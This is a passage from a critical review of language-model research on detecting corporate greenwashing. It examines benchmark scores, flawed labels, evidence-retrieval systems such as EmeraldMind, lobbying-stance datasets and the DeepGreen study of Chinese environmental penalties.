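D₊ is the anchor's average distance to statements on the same topic with a neighbouring label, and D₋ is its average distance to all the others. The penalty disappears once D₋ exceeds D₊ by the margin *m*, usually 0.05. If the anchor is labelled as implemented, plans on the same topic should end up closer to it than indeterminate remarks.

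The two objectives partly conflict. Under Braun and colleagues' pairing rule, "all the others" includes statements with the same topic and label as the anchor. Contrastive learning pulls those statements closer to the anchor, while the ordinal objective pushes them away.

The two objectives therefore have to be weighted against each other throughout training. In Braun and colleagues' equations, one component, gated feature modulation, compares the two scaled penalties for each statement and gives more weight to the larger. This is simpler than their description of it as a filter that strengthens relevant features and dampens noise such as boilerplate. Another component, MetaGradNorm, balances the objectives over the course of training by giving more influence to whichever has made less progress since the start. A second stage then fine-tunes the model on A3CG in the usual way.

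### Two models gain on new topics and four lose

The team applied the method to T5 and to five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the larger models they trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, and left the rest frozen. Each cell gives the F1 score with ordinary fine-tuning and then with COGLM:

| Model | Seen topics | Unseen topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 64.51 → 67.59 | 44.66 → 49.04 | 19.85 → 18.55 |
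| Llama-3-8B | 57.49 → 62.31 | 41.76 → 41.13 | 15.73 → 21.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.34 → 62.07 | 42.86 → 40.04 | 19.48 → 22.03 |
| Gemma-7B | 58.42 → 60.53 | 40.25 → 39.57 | 18.17 → 20.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.24 → 59.41 | 42.46 → 39.10 | 15.78 → 20.31 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 40.38 → 47.25 | 31.88 → 32.92 | 8.50 → 14.33 |

With COGLM, T5 scores 49.04 on unseen topics, above GRACE's 47.51 and the best prompted model's 42.03. Braun and colleagues write that the method also improves five larger models on seen topics "without any degradation in unseen results", but in their own results four of the five got worse on unseen topics, and the gap between seen and unseen topics widened in all five.

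Even the 4.4-point gain for T5 is uncertain. About four-fifths of it comes from the split that leaves out community outreach, management and business compliance, where the score rose from 35.89 to 46.44. On another split, the score fell slightly. Ordinary T5 scored 41.12 in Ong and colleagues' tests and 44.66 in Braun and colleagues' tests, so two runs of nearly the same setup differed by 3.5 points, almost as much as the gain credited to the method. Braun and colleagues used a single random seed, so their results don't show how much of the gain another run would reproduce.

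T5 and the larger models were also trained too differently for us to conclude that small models are better at this. T5 had up to 100 passes through the training data with all its weights trainable, while the larger models had four to six passes with most of theirs frozen.

Braun and colleagues describe a trade-off between a rigid internal structure and generalization. They argue that if the margin is too large, the model separates the training statements too strictly and becomes less flexible on new ones. A plausible reason is that the model learns how to arrange statements from particular topics. A finished action on workplace safety is usually a training session or an inspection, while on emissions it is a fall in tonnes emitted. A model that groups finished actions tightly around sessions and inspections may not recognize a fall in emissions as one.

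Their tuning runs on Llama-3-8B suggest that the ordinal scale is not the main cause of the lower scores on unseen topics. With emissions, waste and resource use left out of training, plain LoRA scored between 44 and 49 on those topics, depending on the settings. Adding contrastive learning alone cut this to between 36 and 38. Adding the ordinal objective as well left it between 34 and 40, and gating brought it back to about 44 or 45, still no better than plain LoRA. Neater clusters didn't guarantee better transfer either. On the second split, diagrams of Mistral-7B's internal space show that the full method grouped statements more tidily by topic, but its score on unseen topics fell from 50.00 to 43.61.

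### Newer models on a related test

There appear to be no published A3CG scores for the frontier models of late 2026. The nearest later test is in *ESGPT* (Lee and Kim, 2026), which used A3CG only as training material. Lee and Kim tested models on five related tasks, including ClimateBERT's commitment and specificity labels, without giving the models examples. GPT-4.1 averaged 68.67% accuracy, GPT-5.1 67.66% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 66.26%. Llama-3.1 8B, a far smaller model from 2024, averaged 67.00%. Lee and Kim's own fine-tuned model, also with 8 billion parameters, averaged 73.37%.

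Models of such different sizes score within three points of one another, so the labels may be partly limiting their scores. One test passage, which describes a company's safety training and competency checks, is officially labelled as containing a target, commitment or promise. The GPT and DeepSeek models classified it as containing none, which is defensible because the company was describing what it already does. The fine-tuned model's answer matched the official label. Lee and Kim credit it with recognising an implicit signal, but it may just have learned how people label such passages.

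A less excusable mistake involved a company report that quoted the United Nations Environment Programme on what the world must do to limit warming, such as phasing out coal. GPT-5.1, both DeepSeek-V4 models and the fine-tuned model all classified this as a climate commitment or action, though the company had promised nothing. Ong and colleagues found that the models of 2024 also confused who was acting.

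### A false statement can get the best label

A3CG's "planning" label covers both dated targets and open-ended commitments, but without a date an auditor doesn't know when to check. The dataset *ML-Promise* (Seki, Shu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating the two. According to Lee and Kim, its labels include when someone could verify a promise: already, in less than two years, in two to five years, or later.

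A more serious limit is that a statement can earn the "implemented" label without being detailed or true. Braun and colleagues define the label as action with verifiable details and put it at the top of a scale of "progressively stronger evidential grounding". But under the annotators' rules, a statement only has to indicate that the company has acted, which is how the unspecified conservation efforts outside the palm plantations qualified. Corvane's claimed 25% cut would qualify too, despite the 15% in its own table, because the label depends only on what the company says. If a company learned that a tool ranked its statements on this scale, the easiest way to improve its score would be to write about its plans in the past tense.

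## Sixty-one studies and no verified case of greenwashing

The ClimateBERT and A3CG labels don't show whether a company misled anyone. Calamai and colleagues surveyed 61 studies on parts of the problem and found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases for testing a tool. Researchers have proposed many warning signs, such as an overly positive tone, but only a few have tried to check them against actual cases.

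The choice of proxy can reverse a tool's verdict on a company. In one of the surveyed studies, Clarkson and colleagues used writing style alone to separate good from bad performers on corporate social responsibility, with an F1 score of 96%. More complex language went with better ratings. In another, Gorovaia and Makrominas found that companies that had violated environmental rules wrote longer, more positive and harder-to-read reports than companies with clean records. A tool trained on the ratings might count convoluted prose in a company's favour, while one trained on the violations would count it against the company, and each could score very well against its own proxy.

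### Which tasks models can do

Scores from different studies are hard to compare, so three of the survey's authors ran the tests again under equal conditions. Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, collected 29 public datasets and tried several methods on each. The simplest was TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that appear everywhere. They also fine-tuned two small models and prompted three LLMs from 2024 without giving them examples. These are some of their F1 scores, averaged over the categories in each dataset, out of 100:

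| Task | Random guessing | Word counts | Better fine-tuned model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this paragraph about the climate? | 42.8 | 79.3 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
| Is it about water? | 42.7 | 84.6 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Does it make an environmental claim? | 42.8 | 80.5 | 91.2 | 86.8 |
| Is it specific or vague? | 48.9 | 72.4 | 77.5 | 71.6 |
| Does this news sentence treat warming as serious? | 29.5 | 59.2 | 75.3 | 69.8 |
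| Does this evidence support the claim? | 28.4 | 46.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |
| Which fallacy does this text contain? | 13.3 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 27.4 |

Finding climate text and sorting it by topic are close to solved, but these tasks are easy because a paragraph about water usually contains the word "water". Models score lower when the answer depends on judgement or on how two statements relate. The fine-tuned models did no better than guessing on fallacies, such as generalising from too few cases.

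Over all the datasets, the better fine-tuned model averaged 74.7, GPT-4o-mini 69.8 and word counts 69.2. The small gap between GPT-4o-mini and word counts is a poor measure of how well the model reads, because some of the labels were never meant as labels. In one dataset, the label is which of eight survey questions an insurer was answering. Word counts scored 81.2 there and GPT-4o-mini 58.5, because a trained method can learn the patterns in the replies to each question, while a prompted model has to guess what the label means.

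*Large language models for sustainability reporting* (Mousavian Anaraki, Croce and Basili, 2025), a more optimistic review from the same year, selected 21 articles from 2017 to 2024 and concluded that LLMs offer "remarkable accuracy". That fairly describes the top rows of the table, but it doesn't carry over to detecting greenwashing, which nobody had measured on any scale.

### Scores with nothing to compare them to

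An F1 score means little unless you know what a trivial method would score. Calamai and colleagues found that only 9% of the papers they studied compared their models with random guessing or with always choosing the most common answer. Fewer than half reported a keyword method, and three reported human performance. Only seven gave any measure of uncertainty, although many papers claimed improvements of less than one percentage point.

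These omissions can make a model look worse or better than it is. The best model in the survey's table for one set of science news articles has an F1 of about 55%, which is better than it looks because there are 20 categories and random guessing gets 5%. Friederich and colleagues tested how well models find climate risks in annual reports, keeping risky and irrelevant passages in realistic proportions. Their best model scored 49.6%. Suppose one passage in twenty had concerned a climate risk. A program that always answered "no" would have an F1 of 97% on the irrelevant passages and 0% on the risky ones, for an average of 49%. The model might have been hardly better than that program, or much better if the proportions were different. Calamai and colleagues could not tell, because the dataset isn't public.

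Human scores on the same task make a model's score easier to judge. Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of "neutralization techniques", excuses such as denying responsibility or harm. The best model reached 68%, close to the 70% that people reached. On the news sentences about warming, people matched the official labels 71% of the time, and a fine-tuned model matched them 75% of the time. The model probably scored higher because it had learned the labelling panel's habits, not because it understood the sentences better.

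### One word can change the answer

Calamai and colleagues gave ClimateBERT's climate classifier two made-up sentences. It labelled "The company produced 10 million solar panels this year" as climate-related, but not the same sentence about computers. The label is defensible because solar panels are related to the climate, but if making them is the company's business, the sentence is an ordinary production figure. The classifier is also the first filter in the Cheap Talk Index, so a production figure that passes it could count as a specific action already taken. A solar company would then look less vague than a computer maker that writes the same way.

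Oppong-Tawiah and Webster scored corporate tweets for greenwashing by their style. They measured features such as length, detail, hedging and emotion, then calculated how far each tweet was from an ideal profile of truthful or deceptive writing. One tweet with a high greenwashing score began "Read about #[company's] commitment to a #lowcarbon future" and gave a link. The tweet only invites people to read a web page, which might contain a detailed plan or nothing of substance. Oppong-Tawiah and Webster also reported that greenwashing correlates with weaker financial performance, a finding that depends on scores like this one.

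Small changes in wording can also flip a classifier's answer. Woloszyn and colleagues trained models to find green claims in marketing tweets. Human labellers agreed well (an alpha of 0.82) and the best model scored 92%, but the models were sensitive to swapped characters or words. Calamai and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied on particular words and understood the tweets only superficially, though they caution that the dataset is small.

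### Why proven cases are scarce

People disagree about what counts as greenwashing even when they agree on the facts. If Corvane devoted ten pages to its one low-carbon kiln, some researchers would call that misleading, and others would see staff proud of an early success. The evidence is often scattered over several documents and takes expertise to judge, so a labeller who sees one paragraph may be unable to decide.

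Researchers also take a legal risk when they publicly accuse a named company of greenwashing. If they labelled Corvane's claim as greenwashing in a dataset and couldn't substantiate the label, Corvane could sue for defamation. Labels that annotators barely agree on would be a poor defence. Removing the company's name would lower the risk, but then nobody could look up its permits or emissions to check the label.

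Calamai and colleagues suggest relying on judgements already made by courts, regulators and investigative journalists. A researcher could then report that Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) upheld a complaint, without making a new accusation. They also suggest using narrower definitions and linking a statement to the rule it may breach instead of calling it greenwashing. The EU's ban on generic environmental claims would suit that approach, because two people can check whether a packet says "climate-friendly" and gives no explanation.

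One small dataset of this kind, GreenClaims, already exists. *EmeraldMind* (Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of 91 claims drawn from news reports and regulatory records such as the ASA's. The paper credits the dataset to Mattia Fornasiero, whose master's thesis, *Exploring the effectiveness of Large Language Models in greenwashing detection* (2024), tested LLMs on marketing claims. Kaoukis and colleagues could use only 51 of the claims because they needed a matching sustainability report for each one. Of those, 24 were greenwashing and 27 were not.

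Their best system, which used the open model Gemma 27B and could decline to answer, got 36 of the 51 claims right, compared with 27 for always answering "not greenwashing". This result is encouraging, but with only 51 claims, a few different answers would change it noticeably.

To get more data, Kaoukis and colleagues had an LLM write 620 claims from news articles and label them. The best system got 62.6% of these right, counting refusals as wrong, while always answering "not greenwashing" would get 63.7%. On the claims it answered, the system got 83.8% right. However, these scores only measure agreement with the LLM's labels.

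### Learning only from those who were caught

Regulators' rulings would be better labels than vague wording, but they are a skewed sample of misleading claims. Suppose companies publish 1,000 misleading green claims, half in adverts and half in reports to investors. Consumers complain mostly about adverts, so regulators rule against 50 of the advert claims and only 5 of the report claims. A tool that catches 90% of the advert claims and 30% of the report claims has a true recall of 60%, but its recall measured on the 55 rulings would be about 85%.

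The supposedly clean examples cause a bigger problem. If researchers treat every claim without a ruling as sound, 945 misleading claims are mislabeled as clean. A perfect tool would flag all 1,000 misleading claims, but 945 of those flags would count as false alarms, giving a precision of 5.5%. Claims that a regulator investigated and cleared would make better clean examples, though there would be fewer of them and they would resemble the claims people complain about.

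News reports cover more cases, but they add a bias towards companies that journalists find interesting. The *Dataset of "Determinants and forecasting of corporate greenwashing behavior"* (2025), by Eckberg, Dorfleitner and colleagues, lists accusations that appeared in the media and on social media between 2011 and 2023 against companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large European firms. The team collected the accusations by hand and had people grade their severity. The dataset is useful for studying who gets accused, but an accusation doesn't establish that a company greenwashed, and a famous brand will attract more accusations than an obscure cement maker that behaves the same way.

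No large dataset of verified greenwashing cases appears to have come out in 2026. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) draws on real inspection records and penalty decisions, but it tests whether LLMs can make sound enforcement judgements about pollution, not whether they can tell if companies described their conduct honestly.

The closest model for what the survey recommends is work on "AI-washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) presents a dataset of 88,412 observations, each covering one company in one quarter. As a proxy for AI-washing, a rule flags companies that rank in the top 25% of their industry for talking about AI and in the bottom 25% for investing in it. Six experts, including two former enforcement officers, then reviewed a sample. Cases confirmed by China's securities regulator form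 a separate test set. Researchers can use it to check whether a tool trained on the proxy also finds the cases the regulator confirmed, but not how well the tool would do on companies the regulator missed.

### What a stronger model would fix

Most of the surveyed studies fine-tuned small models of ClimateBERT's generation, and the strongest LLMs in the 2025 retest were GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The frontier models of late 2026 are far more capable, but no one appears to have published results for them on the full set of 29 datasets. How much better they could do depends on why the older models failed.

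In the retest, Calamai and colleagues checked 503 of GPT-4o-mini's apparent errors by hand. They judged that the model was wrong in 44.6% of cases, the official label was plainly wrong in 16.6%, and the answer was debatable in 38.8%. These shares are approximate because the reviewers could see both the label and the model's answer, and because agreement was weak when two of them sorted the same errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.395, on a scale that works like alpha's).

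If GPT-4o-mini misses 20 labels in 100 and its misses divide in those proportions, about nine are its own mistakes, three are wrong labels and eight are debatable. A model that made no mistakes would score between 89 and 97, depending on how many of the debatable labels it matched. It could score lower still, because it would also miss any wrong labels that GPT-4o-mini matched.

The model's own mistakes included missing an implied connection, focusing on one word in the prompt and ignoring part of the instructions. Calamai and colleagues expected a larger model to correct many of these, and the results in the table support that expectation. GPT-4o-mini beat the fine-tuned models at weighing evidence and recognising fallacies, the tasks where counting words helps least. Llama 3.1 70B did better still on evidence, scoring 63.7, close to a human score of about 68. A current frontier model should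 also handle swapped letters, and if it knew what the company makes, it could recognise that the solar-panel sentence is a production figure.

A better model can't fix problems in the labels. One dataset has a category for water but doesn't specify whether it includes tsunamis. In another, a passage can be labelled as containing a net-zero target or a reduction target but not both, so no label is fully correct for Corvane's pledge, which contains both. On such cases, an LLM that follows the written instructions carefully may score lower than a fine-tuned model that has learned the labellers' unwritten conventions.

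This may be part of why size helped so little in the retest, where Llama 3.1 70B averaged 67.4 and a version about a ninth as large averaged 65.0. Even so, researchers still use the old labels. Five of the nine tasks Yu and colleagues used to test their new climate model in September 2026 came from the team behind the Cheap Talk Index.

Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, who also wrote the survey, took up narrower questions in *From Disclosure to Evaluability* (2026). They studied the climate transition plans that companies submit to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data through questionnaires. They used LLMs to extract each measure a company described, whether it had begun, any amounts attached to it and which part of the business it covered. The models' F1 scores ranged from 65% to 91%, depending on the task. The plans' lack of detail was a bigger obstacle. Four in five contained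 at most two planned measures with numbers, and nearly 47% of the proposed actions were generic and didn't specify which part of the company they applied to. If Corvane never states which kilns a measure covers, a stronger model can only establish more reliably that the information is missing.

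## Checking claims against evidence outside the company's report

To check a claim such as Corvane's 25% emissions cut, a tool needs something to compare it with. Researchers have tried companies' sustainability reports, their submissions to governments, the open web and records of who runs advertisements. Much of this material is less independent of the company than it appears.

### One claim's path through EmeraldMind

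EmeraldMind, which Kaoukis and colleagues released in December 2025, compares a company's marketing claims with its sustainability report. Suppose Corvane advertises that it "has cut kiln emissions by 25% since 2020".

Before checking any claims, the system stores the report in two forms, as short, overlapping passages of text and as a knowledge graph, which is a database of things and the relations between them. A parser extracts the text and tables, and a model that can read images describes the charts. An LLM then proposes facts in three parts, such as (Corvane, reports, kiln emissions of 8.0 million tonnes in 2020). The system adds a fact to the graph only if it fits a schema, which lists the kinds of things that may be linked and how. For example, a factory can be located in a place but not in a target. The system also merges variant names for the same company, such as "ABC Corp." and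 "ABC Corporation". The graph that Kaoukis and colleagues built from 37 reports has 59,344 links and 53,748 entities, nearly half of which are performance figures.

An LLM reads Corvane's claim and picks out the company and anything else that can be looked up. It records the cut as a performance figure with a value (25), a unit (%) and a year. This step can go wrong when companies use technical terms. For example, "flaring" means burning off gas and belongs under emissions, but a poor parser might file it as a safety incident.

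The search starts from Corvane's place in the graph and collects performance figures up to three links away. It ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the claim and keeps the closest three, with the path connecting each to the company. A separate search returns the eight passages closest to the claim.

An LLM then reads the claim and the evidence, answers "greenwashing", "not greenwashing" or "abstain", and gives its reasons. If the search found both kiln figures, 8.0 and 6.8 million tonnes, the model can work out that the cut was 15% and reject the claim. If the search found only the latest figure, the model can't calculate the cut and should abstain. One version of the system reaches a separate verdict from each store, and another LLM picks the better-supported of the two.

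EmeraldMind would miss the kiln sale. If Corvane's table did show a 25% fall because the company had sold its two oldest kilns, the system would find the table and confirm the claim. The schema has places for penalties, press reports and outside verification, but Kaoukis and colleagues filled the graph from the companies' own reports, so a fine would appear only if the company had mentioned it. The system can catch an advertisement that contradicts the sustainability report, but not a false account that appears in both.

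### More answers and more mistakes

To measure how much the evidence helped, Kaoukis and colleagues also ran Gemma 27B, the model behind EmeraldMind, without any on their 51 real and 620 LLM-written claims. These are the results with a prompt that included a few worked examples:

| Evidence given to the model | Real claims answered (of 51) | Right | LLM-written claims answered (of 620) | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
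| None | 16 | 16 | 121 | 114 |
| Report passages | 39 | 27 | 432 | 368 |
| Knowledge graph | 39 | 35 | 376 | 331 |
| Both | 39 | 36 | 463 | 388 |

(The published accuracy for report passages on the real claims is 77%, which fits 27 right out of 35 answers but not out of 39, so one of the figures is probably wrong.)

In the version for the 2026 ACM Web Conference, Kaoukis and colleagues define accuracy as the share of answers that are right, and coverage as the share of claims that the system answers. Multiplying them gives the share of all claims it gets right. On the real claims, the model without evidence had 100% accuracy and 31% coverage, so it got 31% of all claims right. With both evidence stores, it had 92% accuracy and 76% coverage, so it got 71% right. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because a system can raise it by answering only the easiest claims.

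The evidence mainly made the model answer more often. On the LLM-written claims, it gave 342 more answers with both stores than with none. Right verdicts rose by 274 and wrong ones by 68, so the extra answers are worth having only if a wrong verdict does less than about four times as much harm as a right one does good. That is probably true for a researcher deciding what to read next, but probably not for a newspaper about to name a company. Kaoukis and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong verdicts were false accusations.

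Some of the mistakes may come from the test. The label for each LLM-written claim was based on a news article, while EmeraldMind searched the company's report. If the article and the report disagree, a model that faithfully follows the report is marked wrong.

The system's written reasons are useful because a person can check them, but their quality doesn't reliably show whether the verdict is right. When Kaoukis and colleagues had an LLM judge rank the explanations for the 51 real claims, it ranked the passage-based explanation first 39 times and the graph-based one 12 times, even though the graph-based version got eight more claims right.

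### When the model already knows the accusation

The model still got 16 real claims right without any evidence. Some may have been so vague that it could reject them from their wording alone. But the claims came from news reports and regulators' rulings, so the model's training data may also have included the cases.

Fornasiero, whose 2024 thesis assembled the dataset, found signs of this in older models. Fornasiero labelled a claim as greenwashing if a reputable campaign group or a public authority had accused the company, and as clean if the claim had a relevant outside certification and no formal accusation. The thesis's main system, Green Lantern, split each claim into up to three facts, wrote questions about them, searched the sustainability report for answers and scored the claim from 1 to 6. With GPT-4o, it got 53 of 91 claims right (an accuracy of 0.58), compared with the 48 it would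 have got right by calling every claim greenwashing.

Simpler systems did better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, given retrieved passages and a single prompt, reached 0.70. It caught 40 of the 48 greenwashing claims but also flagged 19 of the 43 clean ones. (Two headings in the thesis's table of errors seem to be swapped, but this reading matches its F1 scores.)

To test whether the simpler systems were relying on memory, Fornasiero took claims from four companies and attributed them to four others whose reports didn't support them. Each system ran with four models, for 16 trials per system, and the right answer was always "greenwashing". Green Lantern gave that answer in 15 trials, the single prompt with passages in six, and the single prompt without passages in five. In one trial without passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no score for a Deutsche Post claim attributed to Tesco because it detected that the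 claim wasn't Tesco's.

The test favours systems that flag readily, because every swapped claim should have been flagged. Green Lantern with Gemini 1.5 Pro had flagged 84 of the 91 original claims, so its success on the swapped ones is little evidence that it was checking the report. With GPT-4o, Green Lantern had flagged only 38 of the 91 and still rejected all four swapped claims. This is better evidence, though four claims is a very small test.

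Fornasiero also tried giving the models a search engine, to find product details missing from the reports. The searches returned news articles containing the accusations that had determined the labels, so the models could look up the answer. Fornasiero dropped the idea, partly for this reason and partly because of the cost.

*An LLM-based agentic system for greenwashing detection* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that combines reasoning models with web search. "Agentic" means that the LLM carries out a task in several steps using tools, such as a search engine, rather than answering from one prompt. EmeraldMind gives a single verdict, but this system scores greenwashing on seven indicators and shows them on a dashboard meant for continuous monitoring. Separate scores suit investors, who may care about one kind of risk more than another, and avoid putting vague claims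 and false claims in the same category. The abstract presents a framework but gives no test set or accuracy figure, so the system can't be ranked against EmeraldMind.

A fair test of such a system would have to hide everything published after the claim was made, including the accusation. In everyday use, people would want the system to find a regulator's ruling. But it would then be repeating the regulator's conclusion, so a good record on famous cases doesn't show that it can judge a claim nobody has investigated.

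### What companies tell governments

A company can also contradict itself by telling different audiences different things. Corvane might praise carbon taxes in its annual report and then ask the finance ministry to exempt cement from one. The think tank InfluenceMap looks for such conflicts on its LobbyMap platform. Its analysts read company websites, social media posts, executives' speeches, financial filings, questionnaire answers to CDP, news reports and submissions to governments. They score the company's position on each of 13 policy topics, from −2 for opposing to +2 for strongly supporting. *LobbyMap Methodology* states that they measure positions against accepted benchmarks, such as the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Investors use the results, and InfluenceMap has checked companies' accounts of their own lobbying for investors since 2017, according to its *Disclosure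 on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*.

Morio and Manning (2023), in *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, turned about 10,600 of these documents into a test for language models. The model has to find the pages that contain evidence, identify the policy and classify the company's stance. For Corvane's letter to the ministry, the right output might be "page 4, carbon tax, not supporting". Morio and Manning trained a separate classifier for each step on documents from before 2022 and tested them on 2,354 later ones. These are some of the F-scores for stance, out of 100:

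| Method | Right stance for the document | Partial credit for overlapping pages | Exactly the right pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 36.8 | 19.8 | 17.5 |
| Word counts | 50.3 | 36.1 | 27.0 |
| ClimateBERT | 52.8 | 39.0 | 26.8 |
| Longformer-large | 57.3 | 44.1 | 31.5 |

Longformer, a 2020 model built for long texts, scores 57.3 on the most lenient measure, which counts a stance as right even if the model took it from the wrong page. The 31.5 is more relevant to an auditor who wants to quote the evidence. Even that score doesn't require the right policy, so a model that finds opposition on page 4 but attributes it to renewable energy instead of the carbon tax still gets full marks for stance.

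The model often answered "supporting" when the analysts had recorded no position or a mixed one. This is a problem for an auditor because mixed positions are likely to contain contradictions. In a pilot comparison of two energy companies, Morio and Manning found that one took conflicting positions on the shift to clean energy, which they treated as a possible sign of greenwashing. This is a reasonable lead, but the company may have changed its mind or taken different positions in different countries.

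A later system uses LLMs. Kolli, Vaghefi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, built a search tool with InfluenceMap that retrieves passages in several languages and asks Qwen3, an open model, to score them. They count a "hit" when the model's score is on the correct side and within one point of the analysts' score, or when both are zero. In the full test, which used a small version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, they got these results:

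| Passages given to the model | Exact score | Hit |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts' own excerpt | 34.5% | 67.3% |
| The top search result | 30.9% | 63.6% |
| All search results together | 27.3% | 65.5% |

The model gave the exact score only about a third of the time even when it had the analysts' own evidence, so better search would do little to improve its accuracy. These percentages all match whole numbers of cases out of 55, so the final test was probably small, and the gap between 67.3% and 63.6% may be only two cases. The figures also can't be compared with Longformer's, because Kolli and colleagues used a different dataset and measure.

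The excerpts may be part of the difficulty. In some cases the model got the score wrong when given the analysts' excerpt but right when given a passage that the search had found, perhaps because the longer passage gave more context. Larger versions of Qwen3 did better when given the right evidence, so a frontier model of late 2026 might do much better still. There seem to be no published results for such a model on this task. Kolli and colleagues recommend using their tool to speed up the analysts' work rather than to replace the analysts.

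Most LobbyMap evidence is also the company's own words, since only the news reports come from outsiders. But a submission to a ministry is harder to fake than a brochure. Corvane can praise a carbon tax in public without consequence, but telling the ministry that it wants the tax might lead to the tax being imposed. This evidence is incomplete, because much lobbying leaves no document for a model to find, such as when Corvane's chief executive opposes the tax over lunch with the minister.

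### Who is behind the advertisement

Kubinec and Mahajan (2025), in *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, tried to connect climate advertising on Facebook and Instagram to the interests behind it. They began with more than 10 million advertisements on social and political issues and used keywords to narrow them to about 1.18 million. Six small open models, including Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B, then classified each advertisement as greenwashing or not. Research assistants separately identified 233 pages with known links to the fossil fuel industry.

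The models flagged far too many advertisements. Three research assistants checked a random sample of 1,000, with up to five minutes to look up the background of each, and found greenwashing in about 1.6%. At that base rate, if a tool caught 90% of misleading claims and cleared 90% of sound ones, only about 13% of the claims it flagged would be misleading.

Kubinec and Mahajan therefore combined the six sets of answers with keywords and the output of a model trained to recognise political positions, instead of relying on any one model. Their statistical method gives less weight to uninformative indicators and produces a score with a range of uncertainty for each advertisement. It could classify only 21.8% of the advertisements with high probability, 3.1% as greenwashing and 18.7% as not.

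It is less clear that the score measures greenwashing. Kubinec and Mahajan looked for "political greenwashing", which diverts climate concern away from costly policies. But one of the ten highest-scoring advertisements reads "Join a group of oil and natural gas lovin' Texans!", and another announces a gas pipeline. Both openly promote gas without any pretence of being green.

Kubinec and Mahajan set which end of their scale meant greenwashing by specifying in advance that "natural gas" pointed towards it and "fossil fuel" away from it. They chose these terms after seeing how often each appeared in fossil fuel companies' own advertisements. That choice partly determined the result when they tested whether the industry and its allies had higher scores, yet they still found only moderate support. High scores were most pronounced among think tanks with industry links, while the oil companies'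 subsidiaries had few.

They also found that US counties more exposed to a move away from fossil fuels received more high-scoring advertising. Kubinec and Mahajan suggest that companies may be defending local assets, but exposure alone explained only about 1% of the variation between counties.

The study's search for hidden connections is its most useful part for an auditor. Kubinec and Mahajan linked pages that had run at least five very similar high-scoring advertisements, and found 352 other pages connected to 31 known industry pages. Many were open about the relationship, such as ExxonMobil's Mexican subsidiary. A wider version of the search also found the Empowerment Alliance, which was not on any of the researchers' lists. The group says it fights for affordable, reliable and clean energy, but investigators at the Energy & Policy Institute had tied it to the gas industry. Investigators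 can use similar wording to decide which groups to examine, though it can't prove that two groups share a funder.

### "No evidence found" and "false"

If a search finds nothing to support a claim, the claim may be false, or the evidence may be outside the sources searched. The right conclusion depends on how much evidence a true claim would have left in those sources.

Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false. The collection contains support for 60% of the true claims, and also for 10% of the false ones, because companies repeat their falsehoods in several places. The tool will find no support for 32 true claims and 18 false ones. If it called all 50 false, it would be wrong about 32 of them. Suppose instead that a fuller collection contains support for 95% of the true claims. Only four true claims then lack support, alongside the same 18 false ones, so a failed search is fairly strong evidence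 that a claim is false.

The thesis's scoring scale blurred this distinction. It had no option to abstain, and claims that were partly true but lacked detail got a 3, which counted as greenwashing. Fornasiero checked 40 of Green Lantern's chains of reasoning and found six with invented or incoherent content, all where the report lacked the relevant information. EmeraldMind's option to abstain is an improvement, because a model that has to give a verdict may guess when the evidence is missing.

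The evidence is also more complete for some companies than for others. LobbyMap covers 1,000 companies, chosen by economic size, so a failed search there for a mid-sized cement maker like Corvane would mean almost nothing. News archives favour companies that journalists already follow. Comparing the news with what companies publish themselves is one way to check for this bias. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) does this for large US companies from 2008 to 2025, using a news database and Facebook posts. On each of five topics, including immigration and the minimum wage, it has fewer than 25 relevant Facebook posts, which is too few for much of a check.

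A company controls some of the gaps in the evidence about its claims. If Corvane removes the kiln table from next year's report, EmeraldMind's correct answer to the 25% claim changes from "greenwashing" to "abstain". To avoid rewarding companies for withholding information in this way (greenhushing), a tool should report abstentions separately and list the documents searched, so that someone with the power to demand the missing figures knows what to ask for.

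## DeepGreen and environmental penalties in China

In *DeepGreen*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's warnings about greenwashing match penalties from environmental authorities, which companies can't delete from the regulators' records. They ran their system on 9,369 annual reports from 3,123 companies listed in mainland China, covering 2021 to 2023. Flagged companies were penalized somewhat more often, and Xu and colleagues conclude that they have established "a causal link rather than mere correlation". Their data don't support that conclusion, because heavy polluters could be both flagged and penalized more often without misleading anyone.

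### From single words to a flag

DeepGreen analyzes the part of the annual report that covers the environment. Ordinary software splits the text into words, removes the most common ones and lists each remaining word once. An LLM then does the remaining analysis in two stages.

In the first stage, the model classifies words one at a time, without their sentences, by whether they relate to environmental disclosure. The accepted words form a dictionary. In the second stage, the model gets the sentences that contain a dictionary word and labels the word "substantive" if the company has done something about the matter, or "symbolic" if it has only mentioned it. According to the prompt, "The corporation responds to the carbon emission policy" is only a slogan, but the term becomes substantive if the company adds that it cleans its polluted gases. Citing the national Environmental Protection Law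 is symbolic, while citing the company's own pollution-control plan is substantive.

Xu and colleagues call this a simulated manual review because the prompts tell the model to act as an outside analyst and follow the steps a human reader would. They also call the model fine-tuned, but they only wrote prompts for it. As with A3CG's "implemented" label, a company can get the better label by claiming an action it never took.

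The system then calculates the share of green terms that are substantive. With X substantive terms and Y symbolic ones,

GI = X / (X + Y)

GI stands for "Green Implement". If Corvane were listed in Shanghai and its report contained 100 green terms, 70 of them substantive, its GI would be 0.70.

A low GI resembles cheap talk, and Xu and colleagues write that a value near 0 reveals greenwashing. But the flag they test against penalties requires a high one:

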